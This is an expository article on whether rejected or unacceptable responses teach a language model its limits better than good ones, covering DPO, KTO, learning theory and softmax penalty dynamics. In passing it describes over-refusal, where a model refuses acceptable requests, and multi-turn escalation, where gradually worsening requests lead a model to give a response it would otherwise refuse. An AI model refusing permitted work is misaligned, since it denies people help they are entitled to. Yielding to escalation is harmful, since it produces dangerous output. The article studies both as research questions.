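# Negative examples in preference training: do unacceptable responses teach a model its limits better than good ones?

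## How preference training uses good and bad responses

Preference training is the stage of building a language model when developers use judgements of whether its responses are good or bad to change how it responds. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. A pretrained model may continue a page with a recipe, an insult or a plan for a burglary, so developers need a way to make some continuations likely and others rare. They can show the model good responses to imitate, and they can also show it negative examples, which are responses marked as ones it should not give. Researchers disagree about how much negative examples add to good ones.

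### From probabilities to preferences

A language model assigns probabilities to text. As Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains, it works with tokens, which are chunks of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

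$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where π is the model, *x* the prompt, *y* the response and *y<sub>t</sub>* its token at position *t*. If a response has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.1. For any one prompt the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so a response can gain only what others lose.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses by raising the probability of the response that a person wrote or approved for each prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used SFT as the first step in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. SFT uses no negative examples. Bad responses lose some probability because the total is fixed, but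 the training does not single any of them out.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then broke each ranking into pairs (six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine). The better response of a pair is the preferred response; many papers call it "chosen". The worse one is the rejected response. From these pairs they trained a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score *r*. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

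$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. In the last step, the language model generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for diverging from the SFT model. RLHF therefore uses bad responses twice, first as the rejected responses in pairs and then as the model's own low-scoring responses.

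Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

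*D* is the set of pairs, and 𝔼 is an average over them. In each pair, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred ("winning") response and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the rejected ("losing") one. π<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained, θ is its adjustable parameters, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The positive number β sets how close training keeps the model to that copy.

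The ratio ρ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. At the start, ρ equals 1 for both responses, so its logarithm is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If the preferred response then doubles in probability while the rejected one halves, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β at 0.1. It falls by the same amount if the preferred response stays where it was and the rejected one drops to a quarter of its starting probability, because the loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios.

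Pairs are expensive to collect, and much everyday feedback does not come in pairs. A user who writes "that's incorrect", for example, labels one response as bad without supplying a better one. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) searched a million real chatbot conversations for users' remarks about the answers. They extracted about 15 times as many negative remarks as positive ones.

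KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, can use such single labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. Each example is a prompt, a response and a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable". Write *r* for log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>), the same measure of change that appears in DPO. The loss is the average of λ<sub>y</sub> − *v*, where

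$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The term *z*<sub>0</sub> replaces the paired response as the point of comparison. It estimates how far the model has moved overall from the reference model, so a desirable response has to gain more in likelihood than this shift, and an undesirable one has to gain less. The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> (λ<sub>y</sub> is whichever applies) let a developer count good and bad examples differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples a total weight of 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. They add that the bad examples may deserve more weight when avoiding the worst outputs matters most, as in preventing toxicity.

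All of these methods are a few years old, and practice has shifted. In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a June 2026 Interconnects podcast, Timbers said that nearly all the leading recipes had dropped DPO and now incorporate preferences through the rewards in a reinforcement learning stage. The openly documented model in *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception and still uses DPO.

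### Unacceptable, rejected and wrong

"Bad response" can mean at least three things, and the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the others. For example, suppose the developer's rules forbid help with theft, and a user writes that a neighbour's bicycle lock has three dials, each numbered 0 to 9, and asks how many combinations it would take to open it. Three possible replies are the plain answer, the miscount and the thief's guide. The plain answer gives 1,000 and suggests asking the neighbour for the code. The miscount gives 30. The thief's guide gives 1,000 and adds a quicker way to find the code and a good time to try it unseen.

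| Reply | Breaks the rule on theft? | Place in a ranking for helpfulness alone | Matches the solution, 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | No | 2nd | Yes |
| Miscount | No | 3rd | No |
| Thief's guide | Yes | 1st | Yes |

An unacceptable response is one labelled as breaking a rule, whatever the alternatives were. Here, only the thief's guide is unacceptable. Yet a labeller who ranks for helpfulness alone makes it the preferred response, and a program that checks the number passes it. If DPO then trains on that pair, with the plain answer as the rejected response, it trains the model to favour the thief's guide over the reply the developer wanted.

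That ranking is plausible. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when a request might be harmful, and asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Their labellers also gave responses absolute yes-or-no labels, such as "Gives harmful advice", but the reward model's loss uses only the comparisons between responses.

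A rejected response is one judged worse than its alternative, so it may still be acceptable. A clumsy solution to a programming problem, for example, can be rejected even though it breaks no rule. Olmo 3's developers deliberately paired usable responses with worse ones, on the theory that the difference between the two matters more than the quality of either.

Preference datasets built for safety often label unsafe responses as preferred and safe ones as rejected. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the results of using GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to judge the safety of both responses in each pair of two such datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two responses even when neither was safe. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because "rejected" often meant less helpful, and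 sometimes the rejected response was a refusal. Of 92,840 pairs, only 10,931 had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. GPT-4o-mini surely made some mistakes, but they would have to be enormous to change the overall pattern.

One of these collections, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), does include absolute labels. It has safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, covering 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, along with separately collected preferences. A developer who trains only on the preferences does not use the information in the safety labels.

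The two kinds of judgement can also disagree when people rate finished models. In the clinical ratings of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B ranked above DeepSeek-Chat on pairwise preference, but it received failing marks for harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for DeepSeek-Chat. Evaluation conditions varied, so these figures are weak evidence of which model is better, but they show that a preference score can hide a safety problem.

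A wrong answer is another kind of bad response. Lambert's *Lecture 5* gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. A program compares the answer with 77 and gives a reward of 1 if they match. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, doesn't need anyone's opinion of the answer. But the miscount about the lock breaks no rule. A model that learns from its wrong sums gets better at sums, and it would take a further argument to show that it also learns what it must not do.

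In practice the categories overlap, since developers mix several kinds of reward in one training run. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards, in which a language model marks a response against a list of written criteria and combines the marks into one number. If one criterion is a prohibition, the mark for it is an absolute label, though good marks on other criteria may outweigh it.

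### What a boundary is

Comparisons alone cannot locate the boundary between the responses a model may give and those it may not. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Every reply about the bicycle lock could score ten points higher without changing any predicted preference, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero by hand, and they set it at the average score of the labellers' demonstrations.

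Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, supply the missing anchor by letting a labeller turn down every response on offer. Their reward is

$$R(x,y) = \tilde{R}(x,y) - C(x)$$

where the first term on the right is the value of the response to the labeller and *C*(*x*) is the value of rejecting them all. A response counts as acceptable when *R* is above zero, and the boundary runs where *R* equals zero. The threshold *C* depends on the prompt: a labeller will forgive a small slip in a poem sooner than in an answer to a factual question. Rho and Lee had quality in mind, not danger, but the same construction works if labellers turn a response down because it breaks a rule.

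The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses has to show in a language model's behaviour, because the model does not store it as a separate part. The model can err by giving responses it should not give or by refusing acceptable requests, which is called over-refusal. A model that refuses everything avoids the first error, but its boundary is useless because it also refuses every acceptable request.

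Ranked pairs can also be treated as absolute labels. To compare KTO with DPO on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues marked every preferred response "desirable" and every rejected one "undesirable". They call this assumption naive, and the bicycle lock example shows why. Depending on who ranked the responses, the miscount and the thief's guide could both be marked undesirable, or the thief's guide could be marked desirable.

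### What the claim says

The claim about negative examples is that, for the same number of labelled responses, a model whose training includes responses labelled unacceptable will learn the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses more accurately than a model that only imitates good ones. This claim involves at least three questions.

Comparing negative examples with good ones raises three questions. The first is whether a single negative example improves a model's behaviour more than a single good one does. The second is whether negative examples sharpen the boundary, so that the model is less likely both to give unacceptable responses and to refuse acceptable ones in cases close to it. This may depend heavily on the choice of examples; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns that obviously bad rejected responses may teach only coarse refusal. The third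 is whether negative examples help more in situations unlike any in the training data, where a model may have to rely only on what it has generalised from a few thousand labels. These questions can have different answers. For example, a model might learn very quickly from negative examples simply by refusing more, without getting better at telling acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

Most preference training makes it hard to test whether bad responses teach a model its limits better than good ones, because every pair contains both. If DPO beats SFT, the improvement may come from the bad responses or from the good ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the good responses matter more.

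New situations matter most where things can get worse gradually. "Escalation" has two meanings in these settings. In simulated crises between states, researchers have a language model play a government and choose among actions that range from talks to armed attack, and escalation means that the model's choices grow more severe as the crisis continues. In a conversation, escalation means that the user's requests grow slightly more dangerous with each turn, until the model gives a response it would have refused to give if the user had asked for it at the start.

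Absolute labels are hard to apply in both settings, for different reasons. A naval blockade may be a defensible response to an invasion but an outrageous one to a quarrel over tariffs, so a list of forbidden actions is not enough. In a conversation, the prompt *x* includes everything said so far, and a sentence that is harmless as an opening reply can complete something dangerous by the tenth turn. Labels collected on single questions and answers don't cover such cases.

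## What a rejection tells a learner that an approval does not

Suppose that every possible response to a prompt has a severity between 0 and 100, and that only responses below some line are acceptable. A learner, such as a language model, starts by treating every position of the line as equally likely. If a labeller approves a response at 20, the line must lie above 20, which rules out a fifth of the possible positions. Rejecting a response at 80 instead would also rule out a fifth, because the line would have to lie below 80.

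On a harm scale from 0 to 100, a label narrows down where the line is more when the response is close to it, whether the label is an approval or a rejection. If the line is at 50, an approval at 45 rules out 45 points of the scale, and so does a rejection at 55. An approval at 2 or a rejection at 98 rules out only two points. A learner that could choose which responses to have labeled would always pick the middle of the remaining range, because either label halves it, and seven labels would locate the line to within a point.

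*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, argues that a single "undesirable" label excludes a whole region of possible responses, while a "desirable" label only weakly picks out one point. On a severity scale, though, both labels cover a region. A rejection at 80 excludes everything above it because the learner assumes that anything more severe is also unacceptable, and the same assumption lets an approval at 20 clear everything milder. Without that assumption about how to generalise, either label covers only the response it was given to.

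When a learner gets only one kind of label, approvals and rejections limit the line from different sides. Approvals can raise its lowest possible position, and rejections can lower its highest. But the rule "everything is allowed" fits any number of approvals, just as "nothing is allowed" fits any number of rejections. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) built a learning method on this kind of elimination, in which a program deletes the rules that conflict with each new example and keeps the rest. Mitchell discussed the method in relation to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

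On the severity scale, the version space (the set of rules that fit the labels so far) is the interval between the highest approval and the lowest rejection. Approvals raise its lower end and rejections lower its upper end, so a learner given only one kind of label can narrow the interval from only one side. A single inconsistent label can also break the method. If a labeller approves a response at 70 and later rejects one at 60, no cutoff fits both labels, and the version space is empty.

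### Learning from approvals alone

A learner can still arrive at the right rule without excluding all the others. Suppose severity is measured in whole numbers and the learner always guesses that the limit is the highest severity approved so far. If every acceptable response eventually appears, this cautious guess will become correct without any rejections.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no strategy of this kind works in general. Johnson (2004) gives a short version of the proof in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. The proof also applies to the severity scale if the scale has no maximum. The possible rules are then "everything up to 1", "everything up to 2" and so on, plus "everything is allowed". An adversary shows the learner approved responses at 1 until the learner guesses the first rule, then adds responses at 2 until the learner guesses the second, and continues up the scale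 in the same way.

If the learner keeps raising its limit to match the responses it sees, the adversary eventually shows it every response. The true rule is then "everything is allowed", but the learner has kept changing its guess forever without settling on that rule. If the learner stops matching, either by guessing "everything is allowed" or by keeping a limit that is too low, the adversary stops adding new responses and repeats the ones already shown. The true rule is then the limit reached so far, and the learner's guess is wrong. The cautious learner fails in the first way, because when everything is allowed it keeps raising its limit and never guesses the true rule.

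Rejections remove the problem. The learner can guess "everything is allowed" until it sees a rejection, and from then on guess that the limit is the highest response approved so far. Once it knows that a limit exists, it can find that limit from the approvals. As Johnson notes, the learner needs positive examples as well as negative ones. The proof also doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so swapping "allowed" and "forbidden" throughout shows that some collections of rules cannot be learned from rejections alone.

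In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) extend Gold's result to false statements by chatbots. Their detector receives a stream of true statements and must determine whether a given language model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is possible exactly when Gold's problem is solvable, which rules it out for most collections of candidate truths. If the detector instead receives both true and false statements, labelled as such, it can succeed for any collection whose members can be put in a numbered list. However, the labelled stream in the proof eventually includes every possible statement, which no training set does.

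Avoiding bad responses is easier than detecting them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that a learner with only positive examples can reach a point after which everything new it produces is valid, provided the possible languages can be put in a numbered list. Their algorithm keeps refining its estimate of what is allowed, and it may end up producing responses from an ever smaller part of the valid ones. So a learner could avoid bad responses without ever seeing one, by producing only responses that are well within what is allowed.

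*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines whether a generator can avoid all invalid output and still be able to produce every valid output it has not already seen. For a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, this is impossible for most collections of candidate languages if the generator learns only from positive examples. Adding negative examples makes it possible for all of them. A model can also avoid invalid output by producing very little, and the paper's extreme example is one that only ever outputs "I am a language model", which is never false but is useless.

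These theorems are the best formal argument for negative examples, though a slightly odd one, because good examples alone could already keep a model from producing unacceptable outputs. In the theorems, negative examples let the model produce the full range of acceptable outputs, which in a chatbot would mean less over-refusal.

Johnson warns against reading Gold's theorem as a fact about ordinary learning. The theorem requires a learner to succeed on every possible order of examples, but allows any finite amount of time. A child has to learn a language from ordinary speech within a few years, after hearing about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate Johnson cites. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, even though real calculators work fine.

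Approved responses alone can be evidence of a limit if a labeller draws them evenly from everything acceptable. Suppose the highest of the first ten is at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the whole scale were acceptable, all ten would fall at or below 60 only 0.6% of the time, so the learner has good reason to suspect a limit. Demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning are not drawn evenly, because a contractor who has to write a good reply has no reason to write one that is barely acceptable. The absence of responses above 60 may then reflect the contractor's standards rather than the boundary. A rejection at 65 would show that the boundary lies below that point.

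### Rare labels carry more information

In information theory, an event to which the learner had assigned probability *p* carries −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits of information. The learner had assigned a probability of 0.8 to each of the two labels, the approval at 20 and the rejection at 80, so each carries 0.32 bits.

If 95% of a model's responses are acceptable, an approval carries 0.07 bits of information and a rejection carries 4.3, nearly sixty times as much. This difference does not by itself mean that a developer should collect rejections.

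A rejection carries more information here because it is rarer. If 95% of the responses were unacceptable, an approval would carry the 4.3 bits instead. A developer who labels the model's own responses also can't choose to get a rejection. Finding one takes about twenty labels, and a typical batch of twenty (19 approvals and one rejection) yields 5.7 bits, or 0.29 per label. A response with an even chance of approval would yield a full bit. The developer would therefore do better to look for responses that could go either way than for bad ones.

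Collecting obviously bad responses adds little information, because the learner already expects them to be rejected. If it gives a 99% probability to the rejection of a murder manual, the label carries about 0.01 bits, compared with about 4.3 bits for a rejection it considered only 5% likely.

Rejections are also less trustworthy when bad responses are rare. Suppose a labeller judges 2,000 responses, of which 1,900 are acceptable and 100 are not, and gets 5% of each group wrong. The labeller correctly rejects 95 bad responses and mistakenly rejects 95 good ones, so half of the rejections are errors, compared with only five of the 1,810 approvals. Real labellers may be more or less accurate, but at any given error rate, the share of rejections that are mistaken grows as bad responses become rarer.

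### One fault is enough

However, rejections can be easier to prove than approvals. A labeller who finds one fault can stop reading. If a long answer about medicines gives a lethal dose on its seventh page, the answer is unacceptable, however good the other pages are. To approve an answer that long, the labeller would have to check every page for every kind of fault. A labeller who rejects an answer can also point to the fault, so a second person can check the decision quickly, whereas an approval often means only that the labeller didn't find a fault.

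Cheng traces this to the philosopher Karl Popper, who observed that one counterexample refutes a universal claim while no number of confirming cases proves it. The comparison fits a single answer, because "This answer contains no faults" is a universal claim about the answer's parts. It fits less well for the rules a learner has to infer, because there an approval can also refute a universal claim. One approval refutes "nothing is allowed", just as one rejection refutes "everything is allowed".

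An approval can sometimes tell the learner more than a rejection. The thief's guide to the bicycle lock has three parts: the number of combinations, the quicker method and the time to try it. If the learner doesn't know which of them the developer forbids, there are eight possible rules, since each part may be forbidden or permitted. If the labeller rejects the guide, at least one part is forbidden, and seven rules remain. An approval is harder to get because it requires all three parts to be permitted, but it would leave only one possible rule.

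A labeller can make a rejection more informative by saying which part of the reply is at fault. Showing the learner two replies that differ in only one respect also helps identify the fault, which is one reason for the interest in near misses.

Cheng goes further and argues that prohibitions converge. Each new one rules out some responses and never lets earlier ones back in, so after enough of them, nearly anything that remains is acceptable. Adding to a written list of prohibitions does rule out responses permanently, but the remaining ones are nearly all acceptable only if the list covers almost every way of going wrong. Cheng describes prohibitions as finite, checkable and stable across contexts, which fits an error like naming Paris as the capital of Germany well but fits instructions on opening a lock poorly, since a locksmith's apprentice may have them and a burglar may not. A model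 could also satisfy the whole list by refusing everything. Cheng accepts part of this criticism and leaves helpfulness, creativity and tone to positive preferences.

Much of Cheng's case is an objection to comparisons. It is a good reason to prefer absolute judgements to relative ones, but absolute judgements include approvals as well as rejections. When people are asked which response is better, their answers mix accuracy with tone, length and much else, and they sometimes prefer a response that flatters them to a correct one. Asking what is wrong with a response is narrower, but so is asking whether it is acceptable, and the answer to that may be yes.

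### Complaints outnumber thanks

The most practical argument for negative examples is that users supply so many of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 15 negative remarks for every positive one in their chat logs. They attribute this to what users stand to gain, since a user who corrects a chatbot may get a better answer but gets nothing for thanking it.

That ratio comes from an automatic search that made many mistakes, so the hand count is more reliable. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in a public collection and excluded those that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. In 77 of these, users commented on the model's answers, 101 times in all. Only nine of the comments were positive. In 37 cases the user repeated or rephrased the request, in 31 they told the model it was wrong, and in 24 they asked for clarification. Requests for clarification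 are weak complaints, since they suggest that the answer was heading in the right direction, but even without them, negative comments outnumber positive ones 68 to 9.

The automatic search used a language model to find such comments. It returned 134 from the 300 conversations, of which 58 matched the ones found by hand, a precision of 43%. It mostly erred in deciding what counted as feedback; among the matches, it never confused praise with complaints.

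Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether the complaints were useful. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a pretrained model with seven billion parameters, on responses that users had praised. They then trained it further with KTO, the method that accepts single labels, on praised responses and a sample of responses that users had called wrong. Three automatic judges compared each version's responses with those of the original pretrained model. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained version won.

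| Training | Eurus-RM-7B | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chats | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Praised responses | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Praised responses, then KTO with complaints | 74% | 75% | 79% |

The complaints seem to have added a small gain to a much larger one, most of which random chats had already produced. Even the small gain is uncertain, because the KTO version had more training than the version it started from, and no control run gave a model the same extra training without the complaints. The researchers also had no human ratings of the KTO version. Still, any gain is mildly encouraging given how noisy the extracted labels were.

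Chat logs contain many responses that disappointed users, but they are a poor source of labels for teaching a model its limits. Users complain when an answer is wrong or misses the point, and most such answers break no rule. Someone who asks for the thief's guide and gets it will probably say thank you, so some unacceptable responses will be marked as successes.

### One response among very many

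The main counterargument is that a demonstration shows a model what to do, while a rejection only removes one option. This difference matters more when there are more options. Suppose exactly one reply is right and the learner considers all the candidates equally likely. With two candidates, rejecting the wrong one or showing the right one gives the learner one bit of information. With four, a demonstration gives two bits and a rejection about 0.4. With a million, a demonstration gives about 20 bits and a rejection less than two millionths of a bit, because 999,999 candidates remain.

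A user who tells the model that 30 is the wrong number of combinations for the lock rules out only that number. One who says "no, it's 1,000" also demonstrates another answer. In the hand count, 18 of the 31 comments that called a response wrong included some such correction. If a model learns from those 18, what it learns should not be credited to the rejection alone.

The argument is weaker when the goal is to teach a model where the limits are. Most prompts have many acceptable answers. A demonstration is just an approval of one of them, often one far from the limit, and it does not show where acceptable answers end.

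It is also weaker when a model already favours a few answers. Pretraining leaves most of the million candidates with almost no probability. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to the miscount of 30, 0.4 to the correct 1,000 and 0.1 to everything else together. If training removes the miscount entirely and the other replies share its probability in proportion to what they had, the correct answer rises to 0.8, although nobody has shown it to the model. This would fit the suggestion in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) that wrong answers unlock knowledge a pretrained model already has. However, the rise depends on the other replies sharing the probability in this way, which a training step that lowers one response does not guarantee.

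## How a penalty changes a model's probabilities

A penalty is a training step that lowers the probability of a response. It does this by changing the scores from which the model computes all its probabilities, and which other responses gain depends on that computation. The lost probability does not go to them in proportion to the probabilities they had before.

### One step through the softmax

A language model gives every possible next token a score, which papers call a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The arithmetic is the same for any fixed list of options, so the options can stand for whole responses for now. If option *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

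$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training that rewards option *y* moves the scores in the direction that raises log *p<sub>y</sub>* fastest. Since log *p<sub>y</sub>* equals *z<sub>y</sub>* minus the logarithm of the sum, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=y] - p_i$$

where the first term is 1 for the rewarded option and 0 for the rest. A reward with step size η adds η times this amount to each score. The score of *y* goes up by η(1 − *p<sub>y</sub>*), and every other score goes down by η*p<sub>i</sub>*. A penalty reverses the signs: the score of *y* goes down by η(1 − *p<sub>y</sub>*), and every other score goes up by η*p<sub>i</sub>*. An option at 0.4 therefore gets forty times the lift of an option at 0.01.

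In the lock example, the model gave a probability of 0.5 to the miscount of the combinations, 0.4 to the correct answer of 1,000, and 0.1 to many other replies combined. One penalty on the miscount, with η at 1, lowers its probability to about 0.30 and raises the correct answer's to about 0.60. The other replies stay at about 0.10 in total, because each has too little probability to rise noticeably. The correct answer therefore gains nearly all the probability that the miscount loses, which is more than its proportional share.

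Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics by penalising their wrong answers. Their paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analyses this step token by token. It differentiates the probability rather than its logarithm, which multiplies every change by *p<sub>y</sub>*, the penalised token's probability. That token's score falls in proportion to *p<sub>y</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>y</sub>*), and the score of each other token, with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, rises in proportion to *p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>y</sub>*. The scores move in the same directions as before, but they change less when the penalised token is unlikely. Sampling has a similar effect on average. When a model trains on its own responses, an unacceptable response with a probability of 0.10 is sampled and penalised only one time in ten.

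Zhu and colleagues see several advantages in this kind of penalty. It largely spares the ordinary grammar in a wrong answer, because a token's probability hardly changes when it is already close to 1 and 1 − *p<sub>y</sub>* is therefore close to zero. Probability shifts to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. A bonus for varied output would instead push down whatever is likely, and can promote implausible tokens because they are rare. The penalty also stops once the model no longer makes a mistake, because there are no more samples of it to penalise.

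All of this works well if the model's next-best idea is a good one. In school mathematics it often is.

### A model choosing in a crisis

Suppose a model in a simulated crisis between states chooses among five actions. The table gives invented starting probabilities and the result of one training step with η = 1.

| Action | Start | Penalty on nuclear strike | Reward for talks | Penalty on conventional strike |
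|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 0.10 | 0.087 | 0.268 | 0.123 |
| Sanctions | 0.15 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.194 |
| Conventional strike | 0.45 | 0.553 | 0.313 | 0.289 |
| Nuclear demonstration | 0.20 | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.272 |
| Nuclear strike | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.099 | 0.123 |

To penalise the nuclear strike, training lowers its score by 0.90 and raises the other four scores by 0.10, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.20. A change in score multiplies an option's weight by *e* to the power of that change. The conventional strike's weight rises from 0.45 to 0.45 × *e*<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 0.706, and the weight of talks rises from 0.10 to about 0.111. The nuclear strike's weight drops to about 0.041. The five weights add up to 1.275, and dividing each by this total gives the second column of probabilities.

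The score for talks rose, but their probability fell because the total weight of all the options grew faster than the weight of talks. The penalty cut the worst act's probability by two thirds, and the conventional strike, the model's most likely choice, gained slightly more than the worst act lost. The probability of some military action, including the demonstration, rose from 0.75 to 0.78.

Rewarding talks instead makes them more than twice as likely and lowers the chance of military action to 0.59, but the chance of a nuclear strike stays at 0.099. A reward lowers the score of every other action in proportion to that action's current probability, so the score for typical behaviour falls most and the score for a rare catastrophe barely changes.

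Which step is better depends on how bad each outcome is. The probability of a nuclear strike is 0.067 lower after the penalty than after the reward, and the probability of a conventional strike is 0.240 higher. Leaving the demonstration aside, the penalty is better if a nuclear strike is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a conventional one, and few people would put the ratio that low. But a developer who wants the model to behave well in most crises would choose the reward.

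The last column is a warning about penalising the favourite. Everything else gains, including the nuclear strike.

The example leaves out a lot, above all that real models generalise across prompts. Each action here has its own score, which nothing else affects. In a neural network the same parameters produce all the scores for all prompts, so a penalty in one crisis also changes what the model does in others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give an approximate formula for the effect of training on prompt *x* and response *y* on the answers to another prompt *x′*:

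$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

*G* is the push from the training example, which is the difference between label and probability described above. *K* measures how similarly the network treats the two inputs, and *A* converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The crisis example amounts to setting *x′* equal to *x* and assuming that *K* links no action to any other.

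Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability it gives to "4" when shown a 9, because the two look alike. Similarly, when they trained language models with DPO, paraphrases of the rejected responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of the preferred ones, although the training data contained neither. A penalty on ordering a nuclear strike would therefore probably spread to other wordings of the same order, and perhaps to the nuclear demonstration as well. That could make the penalty much more useful than it appears from the table.

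It could also make the penalty affect acceptable answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, uses the same formula to measure how training on one prompt changes the first token of the answer to another. If the network treats a burglar's question and a locksmith's question as similar, penalizing it for helping the burglar will also make it less likely to help the locksmith.

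The other omissions matter less for the direction of the result. A real model writes its decision token by token, so a penalty on an order to launch falls on "we" and "the" as well as on "launch". Training also mixes many examples and usually keeps the model near its starting point, so no single example moves the probabilities as far as in the table.

### The squeezing effect

For a very small step, a short calculation from the formulas above shows which options gain. After a penalty on *y*, another option *i* becomes more likely only if

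$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

In the crisis, the squared probabilities sum to 0.285, so after a small penalty step on the nuclear strike, the bar an action must exceed to gain probability is 0.185. The nuclear demonstration, at 0.20, would gain slightly. The larger step in the table raises the bar to about 0.243, and only the conventional strike is above it. If the penalty falls on the conventional strike instead, the bar for a small step is below zero, so every other action gains.

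The sum of the squared probabilities is large when a model puts most of its probability on a few options, as trained language models usually do. If a model gives 0.95 to one token and the penalty falls on a token at 0.00001, the threshold for gaining probability is at least 0.90, so the first token gains probability and all the others lose it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a softmax classifier, a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised option and raises that of the most likely other option. Among the remaining options, "the rich get richer" tends to hold, especially when the penalised option was unlikely to begin with.

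In one demonstration, a classifier chooses among 50 options. When the options start out almost equally likely, penalising one spreads its lost probability evenly across the others. When a few options dominate and the penalty falls on the most likely one, the others in that group gain and the rest barely change. But when the penalty falls on an option with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely option rises sharply and every other option falls, even those that were fairly likely before. A penalty meant to discourage one bad option can therefore make nearly all the good ones less likely too.

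Ren and Sutherland trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, and regularly measured the probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, almost all the responses they tracked became less likely, eventually including the preferred ones (likelihood displacement). The lost probability went to the token that was already most likely at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred responses during SFT, which rose from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suspect that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

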